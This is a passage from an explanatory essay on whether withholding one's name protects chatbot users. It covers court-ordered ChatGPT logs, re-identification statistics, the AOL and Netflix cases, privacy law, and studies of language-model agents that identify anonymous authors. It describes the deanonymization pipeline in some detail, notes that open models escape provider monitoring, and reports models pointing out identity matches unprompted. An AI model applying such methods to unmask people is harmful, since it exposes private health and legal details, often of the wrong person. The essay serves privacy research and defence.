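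OpenAI had reasons to emphasise the procedure's strengths to its users and its weaknesses to the judge, but the two accounts are compatible. Under OpenAI's alternative, the parties would search the sample for text from the plaintiffs' works and hand over only the matches. The news organisations themselves estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations would be relevant in this way, which is about 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. OpenAI proposed using automated classifiers, which sort conversations by type, to study the rest without anyone reading them.

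Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample of 20 million ChatGPT logs in November 2025 and refused to reconsider in December. She reasoned that even conversations containing no news were relevant, because OpenAI's defence relies partly on how people normally use ChatGPT. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that she accepted that users had a real privacy interest but thought three safeguards were enough: the parties had reduced the sample from tens of billions of logs, OpenAI was de-identifying it, and a protective order restricted what the plaintiffs could do with it. Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders in January 2026, concluding that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

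This reasoning doesn't require the conversations to be anonymous. If the nurse's conversation were among them, the lawyers and consultants reading it would see her illness and the assault, and probably her job. But they would have no account to connect it to and little interest in who she was, and a court order would limit what they could do with it. These conditions probably protect her more than the missing name does. The procedure should have removed any name she typed, so leaving it out would matter only if the software missed it.

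In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 78 million and 10 million logs, and told the parties to agree on how to de-identify them, according to an excerpt of her order published by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). In July the news organisations asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting logs and of making the data it handed over unfit for analysis (Darth Sahara, 2026, *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик*). Particle's *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs* summarises the filings and mentions billions of redactions that hid the names of news outlets and reporters.

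The news organisations complain that the procedure removed too much, while OpenAI had warned that it would remove too little. Both could be right, because software that looks for names can delete a reporter's byline and leave a patient's diagnosis. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that in November 2026 the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the case without a trial.

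### Shared links and breaches

Users also publish conversations themselves, sometimes without realising it. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini let users share a conversation by creating a web link to it. By August 2025 search engines had indexed many of the linked pages and web archives had saved copies. Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues used those indexes and archives to collect 102,627 shared conversations for *Chatbot Confessions*, and could analyse 100,342 of them.

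The researchers kept only what the users wrote. Software first searched this text for items with a recognisable format, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and replaced them with coded placeholders. A language model running on the researchers' own computer then looked for disclosures with a less predictable format, such as a health condition or an employer, and rated how sensitive and identifying each one was.

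The researchers found private information in 8,131 conversations, or 8.1%. Location was the most common kind, with 3,485 instances. They also found 1,492 instances of personal names, including the names of people other than the user, 829 of contact information and 327 of health information. They rated about three quarters of the disclosures as low risk.

The study treats 8.1% as a lower bound for chatbot conversations in general, since people presumably share the chats they consider harmless. This is plausible, but the figure is rough. The model was 77.5% accurate against expert judgements, and the rate varied from about 7% for ChatGPT to 37% for Copilot.

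The number of names is more useful for judging the nurse's precaution. Even if every name came from a different conversation, the researchers found names in only about 1.5% of the sampled conversations. Most of these users had left out their names, whether or not they were trying to be careful. ChatGPT also leaves the account holder's name off a shared page by default. A stranger who finds such a page usually has only the text, so the first premise is close to true.

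Here, leaving out her name does help the nurse, because it keeps the page out of the results when a future employer searches for her. She would have to stay careful throughout the conversation, though, since 60% of the disclosures in the longer conversations came in the last quarter. The platforms have since changed their sharing features or removed old pages, but this doesn't affect copies people had already made.

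Breaches vary in how much account data leaks with the text. In March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed names, email addresses and partial card details belonging to about 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. The titles and billing details appeared in different parts of the site, so someone who saw a title such as "Custody hearing after workplace assault" would normally not have seen whose it was. The 2024 breach of Muah.AI, a site that offers AI girlfriends, exposed 1.9 million email addresses together with users' prompts, many of them sexual. Users who had never typed their names in a prompt could still be identified if their email addresses contained their names.

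Withholding a name therefore protects the nurse when others see her words but not her account, as on a shared page or in a leak of text alone. It gives her almost no protection against a subpoena, a discovery request or someone holding her unlocked phone.

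## When ordinary details single out one person

The nurse relies on her second premise, that the details she gives fit many people, to protect her from a stranger who has only her words. Each detail does fit many people, but far fewer people fit all of them.

### Counting the people who fit

Suppose 1% of residents are nurses, one nurse in 20 is within about a year of her age, and 0.4% of people have Crohn's disease. These shares are plausible assumptions. Multiplying the population by all three gives the expected number of other people who fit, in her town of 30,000 and in a city of 3 million.

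| Detail | Others who fit in the town | Others who fit in the city |
|---|---|---|
| Lives there | 30,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Is a nurse (1%) | 300 | 30,000 |
| Is about 41 (1 in 20) | 15 | 1,500 |
| Has Crohn's disease (0.4%) | 0.06 | 6 |

An expected 0.06 other matches per town means that 100 towns like hers would have about six in total, so she is very probably the only match in her own town.

*Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) gives two formulas that turn such counts into probabilities. Let p be the chance that a randomly chosen resident has all the nurse's traits, here 2 in a million, and let n be the population. Each of the other n − 1 residents fails to match with probability 1 − p, so the chance that nobody else matches is (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is 94% in the town and about 0.25% in the city.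 If a reader lists everyone who matches and picks one at random, the chance of picking the right person is (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / (np), which is 97% in the town and 17% in the city.

So the premise is false in the town and roughly true in the city, but one more detail could change the city's result. If one in 200 people who fit the description has a custody hearing next month, mentioning it lowers the expected number of other people who fit from 6 to 0.03, which is below the small town's figure without that detail.

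Multiplying the shares is correct only if the traits are independent. The last step should use the share of people with Crohn's disease among nurses of about 41, not among everyone. If shift work drives half of the people with the disease out of nursing, the town's 0.06 becomes 0.03. If the town has a large hospital and 3% of its residents are nurses, the 0.06 becomes 0.18 instead. Some details add almost nothing because an earlier detail already makes them likely. For example, most nurses are women, so learning that the author is a woman rules out few of them.

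A trait that is common overall can also be rare among people who share another trait. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, describes a Chicago postal area that was mainly a retirement community. Being under 65 is common in Chicago, but fewer than 12 people under 65 lived in that postal area.

The result for the town would hold even with a large error of this kind. The estimate would have to be about 17 times too low before we would expect even one other person to fit the nurse's description. In the city, a much smaller error could make the difference between two other people fitting it and twenty.

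### Birth dates and postcodes

Sweeney made the best-known estimate of this sort. Using summaries of the 1990 US census, she calculated that 87% of the population, or 216 million of 248 million people, were probably the only ones with their combination of sex, date of birth and five-digit ZIP code (the US postcode). The figure fell to 53% when she used town instead of ZIP code, and to 18% when she used county.

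These figures are less surprising given how many combinations of ZIP code, sex and birth date are possible. Cambridge, Massachusetts, had five ZIP codes. With two sexes and a century of birth dates, that makes 365,000 combinations for 54,805 registered voters.

Golle repeated the calculation in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (2006) and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. He couldn't explain the gap from Sweeney's 87% because he lacked details of her method, though he suspected that coarse age data in the 1990 census contributed. His figure is better documented, but recent papers, including the one by Lermen and colleagues, still quote 87%.

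Golle also found that the result depends heavily on the exact birthday. Year of birth, sex and ZIP code together identified just 0.2% of people, and the typical person under 50 shared all three with a group of about 200. The nurse gave her age and not her birthday, so she is fairly hard to identify from her basic demographics, but her job and illness expose her. If she uploads a blood test with her date of birth on it, she loses most of the protection of giving only her age, even if she covers up her name.

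Published datasets usually cover only a sample of people, so a record that seems to fit one person might belong to someone else with the same traits. To address this objection to all such matching, Rocher and colleagues built a statistical model that estimates how likely a person is to be unique in the full population. The model learns from a sample how common each trait is and how the traits go together. They tested it on 210 populations drawn from five collections of census and survey data. When they trained it on 1% samples and it put a person's chance of being unique above 95%, it was wrong about 7% of the time on average.

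"Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models" estimated that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique. The abstract applies the figure to Americans in general, but the calculation used the population of Massachusetts. Fifteen attributes would be a lot for a form to ask for, but a long conversation about a custody case could reveal that many.

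In the 1990s Sweeney identified the hospital record of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts, by his birth date, sex and ZIP code. The model later estimated a 77% chance that her match was right. If the record had also mentioned that he had five children, the chance would have been 99.8%.

### Being unique and being found

None of these estimates identifies anyone by name. Barth Jones (2015) criticises re-identification research for conflating three things: being unique in a dataset, being unique in the population, and being someone a reader can identify. The nurse might be the only 41-year-old nurse with Crohn's disease in a leaked file of a million chats, even if six others who never used the chatbot live in her city. In the small town she is probably unique, but a stranger still needs a source linking her details to her name.

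Sweeney had such a source in the Cambridge voter list, which she bought for $20. It gave each voter's name, address, birth date, sex and ZIP code. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) reports that she later tried a similar method on volunteers who had put their genetic data online. About 579 of them had given their birth date, sex and ZIP code, and she named 241, or 42%. The volunteers' project checked her names and found that 97% were right, counting nicknames as matches. Golle estimates that about 63% of Americans have a unique combination of those three details, so some of the volunteers she couldn't name were probably unique but missing from the records she used.

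Voter lists don't record who has Crohn's disease, and neither would a public register of licensed nurses, though a stranger might find names there. If he could also work out their ages, he could narrow the list to the nurse and about 15 others, leaving him about a one in 16 chance of guessing right. Her clinic and insurer know which of them has the disease, but he has no access to their files. He would need some public trace of her illness, such as a fundraising page or a post in a patients' forum, and a language model can now do much of that searching for him.

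A colleague who has worked with the nurse for years may know about her illness, her age and her custody dispute, and the other parent's lawyer can learn all three from his client in one phone call. Either of them can narrow these details to one person without a register.

### Search logs and film ratings

The AOL release that OpenAI raised in its copyright case is often the first example people give of failed anonymity. In August 2006, AOL replaced each account's name with a number and posted three months of searches online for researchers. The release contained 21,011,340 queries from 657,426 accounts, according to the World Privacy Forum's *FTC Complaint About Search AOL Data Releases* (2006).

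Barbaro and Zeller (2006), in *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*, describe how they traced one of the numbers. The user had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, homes sold in a particular subdivision and several people with the surname Arnold. These searches led the reporters to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn. When a reporter read her some of them, she confirmed they were hers.

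Arnold's searches included her own surname, which makes her case weaker evidence against the nurse's premise. But it still illustrates the risk of a lasting pseudonym. Many people in Lilburn could have searched for a landscaper, but AOL gave all of Arnold's searches the same number, which linked that one to hundreds of her other searches.

Someone who identified Arnold from her searches could also have drawn the wrong conclusion about her health. She had looked up hand tremors, dry mouth and bipolar disorder, but she told the reporters that she often researched illnesses for her friends.

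In 2006, Netflix published 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. The dataset contained only the ratings and their dates, with no names or search terms. Netflix said that even someone who knew all of their own ratings probably couldn't reliably find themselves in the data, because it was only a sample and the company had altered some of it.

Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, tested whether a few ordinary details could single out one subscriber's record in a set of film ratings. Their algorithm starts with what an attacker might know, such as some films the person watched, roughly when, and what they thought of them. It scores every record by how well it fits these details, giving more weight to obscure films, and reports a match only if the best score is well above the second best. Eight ratings,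 with dates off by up to two weeks, were enough to single out 99% of records, even when two of the eight were completely wrong. For 68% of records, two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough.

Narayanan and Shmatikov also compared the Netflix data with the public ratings of a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database, a film website where people often post under their real names. Two of the users matched Netflix records so closely that coincidence was very unlikely, although nobody confirmed the matches. The researchers could guess at one man's politics and religion from his Netflix record. They warned that the sample was too small to estimate how many users they could have found this way.

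Few people would think to hide a film rating. No single rating identifies anyone, but a long list of them is almost always unique, and any rating on the list can help a reader who already knows it to identify the person. The details in a chat about someone's life can identify them in much the same way. Some users change a detail or two instead of leaving them out, but this may not protect them. If a nurse falsely gives her age as 44, a reader who requires every detail to match will miss her, but one who scores how well the whole story fits may still identify her.

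### Recognition by people who know her

Narayanan and Shmatikov suggest that an attacker could learn enough about a colleague's taste in films from a chat at the office water cooler. People who know the nurse already have this sort of information. Recognising someone from scattered facts, none of which names her, is called *jigsaw identification*, a term British journalists use for a danger in court reporting. For example, one newspaper might print an unnamed victim's age and school, another might print how the victim knew the defendant, and the neighbours could put the two together.

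The nurse might mention a flare-up in March in one message, leaving a shift early in another, and the week of her hearing in a third. The table above excludes details like the early departure because nobody can look up what share of a town's nurses left a shift early on a given night. But to the people who worked that shift, the detail may fit only her, so the calculation overstates her protection against acquaintances.

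They can also check a guess in ways that a stranger can't. In *No silver bullet*, Narayanan and Felten (2014) consider two people who share a birth date, sex and ZIP code. A stranger who has one of their medical records, with the name removed, would have only a 50% chance of guessing whose it is. But if the record mentions a condition with visible symptoms, someone who can see both people will know.

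### How often attacks succeed

Most of the cases so far are demonstrations by researchers or journalists who set out to prove a point. To learn how attacks turn out in general, El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011) screened about 1,500 articles for *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*. They found 14 attacks that had re-identified people, six of which involved health data. On average, the attacks re-identified 26% of records, or 34% for health data, but the margins of error were wide, and the true average for health data could lie anywhere from 0 to 74%.

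More importantly, in 12 of the 14 attacks, the data's owners had not de-identified it to any existing standard. Many had just deleted the names. Only one attack on health data involved records that met such a standard, and it correctly identified 2 of 15,000 people, or 0.013%. El Emam and colleagues concluded that the evidence didn't show whether proper de-identification works.

That reading seems right, because the average mixes attackers who wanted to name as many people as possible with others, like the AOL reporters, who stopped after one. Failed attacks may go unpublished, and so may successful ones by people with something to hide. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues also had a stake in the question. They disclosed in a *Correction* (2015) that El Emam had founded the company Privacy Analytics and that all four did consulting work on de-identification.

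The review became part of a dispute in 2014, after Ann Cavoukian and Daniel Castro published a report arguing that de-identification works. Narayanan and Felten replied that it doesn't, at least against someone determined to undo it. They objected that Cavoukian and Castro considered only attackers who use free public data and want to identify people in bulk. This leaves out the spouse, the nosy neighbour and the investigator with one target, as well as an attacker satisfied with identifying 1% of Americans, which is more than 3 million people.

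In *De-Identification*, El Emam and Arbuckle answered that one successful re-identification shows little about everyone else's risk, just as lightning striking one person in a city doesn't mean it will strike the rest. They said their own methods take acquaintances into account, and that the famous failures involved badly prepared data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* likewise denied that Sweeney's success with the genetic volunteers discredited de-identification.

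The two sides had already disagreed about one dataset, a collection of insurance claims released for a $3 million contest to predict hospital stays. El Emam's team had prepared it and put the chance of re-identifying a patient at under 1%. The organisers then hired Narayanan to attack it before its release. He estimated that up to 12.5% of patients could be at risk, because about a quarter of patients had seven or more diagnosis codes, and half of that group could be singled out by someone who knew seven of their codes.

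El Emam and Arbuckle called this unrealistic, since most patients don't know their own codes, and pointed out that Narayanan hadn't identified anyone. They added that someone who already knows that much about a patient would learn little more from the record. Narayanan and Felten acknowledged that El Emam's team had done about as well as anyone could with data meant for public release, but they objected to the percentage because any such figure depends on assumptions about what the attacker knows.

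Narayanan and Felten seem right on that point, and the nurse's case illustrates why. A single figure for her risk would have to average the risk from the stranger with the risk from the other parent, who lived with her and could probably list most of her illnesses. El Emam and Arbuckle's reply that someone who recognised her would learn little more doesn't help her either, because her sister might recognise her from the Crohn's disease and the hearing, and then read about the assault for the first time.

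Narayanan, Huey and Felten (2015), in *A Precautionary Approach to Big Data Privacy*, add that published data gets easier to re-identify as methods improve and other datasets appear. A stranger might be unable to identify the nurse from her shared page this year, but could do so after she joins a public fundraiser for Crohn's research.

For a chatbot user, though, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The reassuring evidence concerns records that experts have deliberately made less detailed, often for readers who have signed an agreement not to identify anyone. El Emam and Arbuckle themselves would call a step as minimal as leaving out a name poor practice. The evidence also comes from tables of data rather than people's own accounts of their lives. A later review, *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, notes that none of the six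 health attacks involved clinical text.

### What the law counts as de-identified

The standard behind the 0.013% result is *Safe Harbor*, one of two routes to de-identification under HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of medical records. HIPAA mainly binds healthcare providers and insurers, not a patient typing into a consumer chatbot, but it is a useful measure of how much a careful data holder has to remove. Safe Harbor lists 18 kinds of identifier, and names are only the first. The list also includes:

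- places smaller than a state, except for the first three digits of a ZIP code where more than 20,000 people share them
- all dates tied to the person, except the year
- ages over 89
- phone numbers, email addresses, account numbers, device identifiers and network addresses
- any other unique number, characteristic or code

The rule covers the same details about the patient's relatives, employers and household members.

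The nurse's message fails to hide her identity because it names her town. If she removed the town but kept her age, job and diagnosis, a reader could narrow her location only to a state. In a state of 6 million people, the earlier assumptions give about 12 others who fit. This would protect her much better from strangers, but a colleague could still recognise the story of the assault.

The other HIPAA route relies on a statistical expert instead of a fixed list. The expert has to de-identify the data, judge the remaining risk of identification to be "very low" and document the method. The nurse's message would be unlikely to pass, since she is probably the only person in town who matches its details.

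The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, sets a broader test. Data is anonymous only if nobody is "reasonably likely" to identify the person "directly or indirectly", according to the summary of Recital 26 in *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026). "Indirectly" covers combinations such as the nurse's job, town and illness, so the law still applies to data without direct identifiers if someone could trace it to a person.

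Under the UK's standard for health data, a reader who knows all the recorded traits must not be able to narrow the candidates to fewer than five. The GDPR sets no such minimum. In her town, the nurse's details would almost certainly fail the UK test. In the city of 3 million, they would have about an 85% chance of passing if she didn't mention the hearing.

Her unnamed conversation fails the European test, so it still counts as personal data. This helps her, because a company subject to the GDPR can't avoid its duties on the grounds that she never gave her name.

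## Language models that search for the person behind a conversation

The nurse is probably the only person in her small town who fits the details she gave. A stranger who has her conversation would still have to find her name, which until recently could take a skilled person hours of searching. A language model with web access can now do much of this work by listing what the conversation reveals about its author, searching for people who match, and comparing the candidates.

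The chance that this would lead a stranger to the nurse is harder to judge. Researchers have reported success rates from about 3% to 67%, and most of the people they looked for had far more information about themselves online than she does.

### How the search works

Lermen and colleagues divide the task into four stages. Their design follows the attack on Netflix's film ratings but replaces that attack's formula with language models, so it can work on ordinary prose.

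The system first uses a model to condense everything the unnamed person wrote into a short profile that includes facts the person only implied. The nurse's profile would have her age, job, town, illness and court date. It might also include her night shifts, if she mentioned driving home at eight in the morning.

Next, the system searches for candidates. It converts each profile into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, so that similar profiles get similar numbers. A computer can quickly compare one embedding with tens of thousands of others and keep the closest (the top 100 in one experiment). "Ward sister with inflammatory bowel disease" would have a similar embedding to "nurse with Crohn's", even though the phrases share almost no words.

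A stronger model then compares the candidates on this shortlist with the unnamed profile and picks the best match, or none. Its reasoning can reveal problems that a similarity score doesn't capture, such as a candidate having moved away before the events in the text.

Finally, the system gives each proposed match a confidence score, and the attacker sets a threshold below which it offers no name.

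Lermen and colleagues tested this system on 987 people with LinkedIn profiles. Each person also had one of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts from which the researchers had removed direct identifiers. With the threshold set so that 99% of the proposed matches were right, the system found the accounts of 45.1% of the people. A version of the Netflix method found 0.1%. Most of the improvement came from the reasoning stage, since extraction and search alone found 4.4%.

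This test started with a name and looked for the unnamed account, as the other parent might do to find what the nurse had posted. A stranger who has her conversation must start with the text and look for the name. The web search that correctly named 226 of 338 Hacker News users, at 90% precision, worked this way. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

The LinkedIn test bears on the nurse's second premise, which relies on there being many people like her. When the researchers increased the number of candidate accounts from 1,000 to 89,000, recall at 90% precision fell only from 68.3% to 55.2%. The drop was small for a crowd 89 times as large because most of its members looked nothing like the person the system was searching for.

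### Interviews and chat logs

A forum profile can build up over years, but the nurse has written only a few paragraphs to a chatbot. Her conversation is more like the 1,250 interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025, in which an AI interviewer asked professionals, including 125 scientists, how they used AI at work. Anthropic had removed some identifying details from the transcripts.

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) first used a model to pick out the 24 interviewed scientists who discussed published work. A model with web search then looked for the publications and found them for six of the scientists. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Some of the publications were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author, while a paper with several authors only narrows the search to a team.

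Lermen and colleagues later searched for 33 of the same scientists. Their system produced names for 11 of them, and they judged nine of the names correct. They couldn't be certain, because they had no list of participants to check against and had to compare each transcript with the candidate's public record.

Li found that in several interviews, the scientists revealed the facts that made their projects recognisable in answer to the AI interviewer's follow-up questions. A chatbot could draw out similar details by asking the nurse when her symptoms started or who else was on the ward that night.

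When Li reported the problem, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their transcripts and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It described its own redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". The participants' anonymity therefore depended on withholding identifying information, much as the nurse's did. But the interviewer had asked the scientists to walk it through a recent research project, which is hard to do without describing the project.

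Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested the search on real ChatGPT logs. They started with 1,916 sessions and had a model select 30 conversations that raised privacy concerns. They masked names, email addresses and file paths, then gave all 30 conversations to a model with web search. It named one person, and the name was correct. A rough location and an affiliation suggested a broad group, the person's role and research topic narrowed it, and clues about publications left a few candidates. The dates of events mentioned in the chats matched only one candidate's public career history.

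Ko and colleagues could confirm the name because the logs came from their own group, where at most 12 people could have written them. Several of the 30 conversations may have had the same author, so finding one name doesn't mean the success rate was one in 30. The person identified also had publications and a public career history, which many patients don't have. Ko and colleagues say that such cases can't establish how often authors can be identified this way. For most of the other conversations, the model could only narrow the author down to a broad group.

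The same researchers returned to the AOL search logs. They removed histories in which users had identified themselves, as Thelma Arnold did by searching for her own surname, and chose 40 in which the same places, jobs or interests kept coming up. For ten of these users, a model with web search proposed an identity that the researchers could support with public evidence. The researchers had picked the 40 for their promising clues, so this one-in-four rate doesn't apply to AOL users in general. The result does suggest that people can be traced from a search history even if they never type their names.

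A model may also identify someone without being asked. Ko and colleagues gave models pairs of small artificial tables, one with identities and one without, and asked for an ordinary business analysis. Exactly one person appeared in both tables. Claude 4.5 pointed out the match in 70% to 80% of cases, and GPT-5 in at most 25%. Each table had only ten records, so finding the match was much easier than searching the web. Still, someone who only wants a document analysed might learn who is in it.

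### An experiment with known answers

Researchers who study real transcripts usually can't check whether they have found the right person. *AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) avoided this problem by using invented transcripts. Wen and Li chose 822 people who had taken public questions on Reddit and linked to web pages about themselves. A model gathered facts from those pages and invented an interview with each person about using AI at work. The model was told to hint at direct identifiers instead of stating them, and reviewers removed any that it stated anyway. People who tried to tell the invented interviews from real ones did no better than chance.

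Wen and Li then asked 15 combinations of model and settings to name the interviewees. They blocked search results from the Reddit forum where they had found these people. The best five combinations named between 47.0% and 48.3% of the interviewees.

Three models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, could name 15% to 28% of the interviewees without searching the web. They had apparently learned enough about these people in training, so someone that well known can't prevent identification by taking down a web page. Anyone can also download and run all three models, so a company that monitors its own chatbot for attempts to identify people would not see requests made to these models.

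Wen and Li also tested whether masking would help. They used software to mask names of people, places, organisations and the like in 143 interview transcripts from which at least one configuration had already identified the person. After masking, at least one configuration still identified the person in 85.3% of them. That figure doesn't apply to masked conversations in general, because the sample included only interviews already known to be vulnerable. Average accuracy across configurations fell from 75.1% to 62.0% on the sample.

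The software had changed only 0.42% of the characters. Much of what identified the interviewees was in ordinary phrases with few names to mask, such as the description of a job together with a project and the years it took. Similarly, software could remove the name of the nurse's town from her message and still leave her age of 41, her job, her Crohn's disease, an assault at work and a custody hearing.

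Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, cutting average accuracy to 34.2%. In 44 of the 143 transcripts, no configuration could identify the person. But the replacements sometimes missed passages that revealed a true detail. Some models also detected that the false details contradicted the rest of the evidence and treated them as transcription errors.

### Why the results differ so much

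Wen and Li searched for the people in all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews before building their invented ones. They found matches for 43 of the real interviews (3.4%), compared with nearly half of the invented ones.

Part of the gap comes from the method. The main search of the real interviews used a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini. Wen and Li repeated each promising search up to four times and kept a match only if the same person came up at least three times. This rule could have made the 3.4% too low by discarding correct names that came up less consistently, or too high by keeping wrong ones, since a model can make the same mistake three times.

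Most of the gap probably comes from who the people were. All 822 people in the invented interviews had web pages about themselves, and a model wrote the interviews using facts from those pages, so there was matching text to find. Many of the real interviewees may have had no public page that mentioned what they told the interviewer.

Fame alone does not make someone easy to find. Counting only the names that models gave with high confidence, the average configuration found 51% of the professors and 6% of the actors. Wen and Li attribute the gap to the kind of information that is public. A professor's university, subject and publications together point to one person, while an actor shares each film credit with a large cast. The invented interviews with actors also included fewer of their known details, which may have contributed. In a related result, Iyyer (2026) found in *Frontier models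 need only one text* that models' accuracy at guessing who wrote a text depended on how much of the author's writing they had seen in training.

The models' main difficulty was finding a page that named the right person. Even the most successful configuration found one for only 53.3% of the interviewees. Once such a page appeared in the results, the models identified the person 91.2% of the time. The nurse's risk of being identified therefore depends a great deal on whether any page connects her name with what she wrote.

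The choice of subjects also raises the published rates, and not only for the Hacker News users, who had already linked their accounts to their real names. Both Li and Lermen's group searched only for scientists who had talked about their research. Counting the nine scientists Lermen's group found against all 125 in the dataset lowers the rate from 27% to about 7%. Lermen's group also tested the model on 36 Reddit users who had posted their LinkedIn pages to get advice on their CVs. The model correctly named nine. It failed to identify many of the others because they had discussed software jobs without mentioning an employer or a project.

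People who share more are also easier to identify. In their hardest test, Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films in both a large general forum and a smaller specialised one. They treated each user's posts in the two forums as separate accounts and tried to match them using only opinions about films. When they required 99% of matches to be correct, they matched 2.8% of users. When they allowed one match in ten to be wrong, they matched 8.5% of users overall, including 3.1% of those who had mentioned one film in both forums and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

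A short text can be enough to identify someone if its details are distinctive. Each interviewee's answers in Wen and Li's transcripts total only about 800 words, and a worried person could easily type that much to a chatbot in one evening. If a leaked file grouped the nurse's chats by account, a model would have far more text than that.

### When the search names the wrong person

In most of these experiments, the attacker knew that a correct match existed. An attacker with a leaked file of conversations wouldn't know this. Many of the users might have no public trace that matches what they wrote, and any name the system gave for one of them would be wrong.

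Suppose a stranger has conversations from 10,000 users, and his system correctly names half of those who can be found. For simplicity, assume it gives no name for the other half. It gives a wrong name for 1% of those who can't be found.

| Users who can be found | Named correctly | Named wrongly | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 250 | 95 | 72% |
| 50 (0.5%) | 25 | about 100 | 20% |

The system is equally good in both rows. Precision falls from 72% to 20% only because there are fewer people to find, while almost as many people as before can be named by mistake. A stranger who read that the system was 90% precise on Hacker News users could trust its answers far too much when using it on patients.

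Lermen and colleagues give a general formula for this. Let π be the share of users who can be found, R the share of those whom the system names correctly, M the share of those whom it names wrongly, and F the share of the remaining users for whom it gives any name at all. Then

precision = πR / (πR + πM + (1 − π)F).

The example sets R to 50%, M to zero and F to 1%, but real error rates can be higher. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, tested whether a provider could match unlabelled prompts to its past users. The provider could match up to about 10% of users in the WildChat collection, but only by also falsely matching 10% of the people who weren't past users. With F at 10%, precision in the first row of the table would fall to about 21%.

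An attacker can lower F by raising the confidence threshold. If he reduced it to 0.1% without losing any correct names, precision in the second row would return to about 72%, though in practice he would lose some. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one user in 10,000 could be found, their system would still name 9% of those findable users at 90% precision.

That estimate seems too optimistic. For the formula to give 90% precision, F has to be about one in a million. The researchers measured F on about 5,000 users who had no match, so the best possible result was that the system named none of them. Even that result would be consistent with a true rate as high as about 0.06%, at which fewer than 2% of the names would be right. The test shows that the system can produce very few false matches, but it doesn't show that there are few enough to search for people this rare.

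Low precision may not keep a stranger from relying on the name a model gives for the nurse, because the stranger may not know that the name is probably wrong. In Wen and Li's experiment, when a model had found a page with the right person's name but gave a different answer, that answer named a specific wrong person 81.6% of the time. Such an answer can come with a link to a real page and an explanation of why the details fit.

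The model might settle on the wrong person, such as another nurse in the same town who once posted about her bowel disease. The stranger could then link her to an accusation of assault and a custody dispute that she knows nothing about. She would struggle to prove that she didn't write an unsigned message, even if she had never used a chatbot.

False details can increase this danger. If the nurse gives her age as 44 to protect herself, her description may fit a 44-year-old colleague better than it fits her. Wen and Li point out that any defence that sends an attacker to an unrelated person moves the harm to that person.

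### Patients and litigants

There is little direct evidence about private people with medical or legal troubles, partly for ethical reasons. To measure how often a search finds real patients, researchers would have to identify people who had never agreed to it. Wen and Li warn that their figures don't estimate the risk to the general population, since they studied only people who had made themselves public.

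Medical studies can avoid exposing anyone by using records without names, but then they can't measure identification itself. In *PrivMeSA* (2026), for example, a model reads the messages that a medical AI system sends during a hospital visit and extracts details such as the patient's demographics, vital signs and symptoms. The researchers then count how many of the 205,504 patients in a hospital registry match those details, and treat the patient as re-identified if ten or fewer match. Because the registry has no names, the test measures only the size of this matching group, known as the anonymity set. The review *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* also describes the risk that remains after de-identification as hard to quantify.

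*Anonymity at Risk?* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023) is the most direct study for litigants, but it is already old. It tested whether language models could name people in anonymised Swiss court decisions. The models did well on Wikipedia pages with the names masked but struggled with the decisions, and the paper concluded that the risk of re-identification was minimal in the vast majority of cases "for now".

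Models have improved a great deal since then. In 2026 a US federal appeals court published misconduct reports about a judge without giving the judge's name, district or gender. Joe Patrice of the legal news site Above the Law gave the reports to two models with web search, and both named the same judge after about ten minutes, according to *A.I. helps re-identify anonymized data* (2026). The reports mentioned a "District Attorney", which ruled out Florida, where local prosecutors have a different title. The models narrowed the list further with public facts about judges' careers, and one checked court dockets.

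This should caution anyone who relies on the Swiss result, but the nurse doesn't have a federal judge's documented career. Whether her custody case leaves a public trace depends partly on where she lives. *Open Data, Privacy, and Fair Information Principles* (2025) reports that Dutch courts replace private litigants' names with neutral terms such as "plaintiff" when they publish decisions online, while other countries often leave the names in. If her court published a decision naming her and her former partner, a search based on details of the dispute might find it.

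Private people may also have more about them online than they realise. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) gave a model the identities of consenting volunteers and had it use public sources to answer intrusive questions about their families, relationships and whereabouts. The model did as well as professional investigators at an eighteenth of the cost. It worked out one volunteer's home address from the domain name of a family email account. It also identified another volunteer's father, although neither had ever publicly mentioned that they were related.

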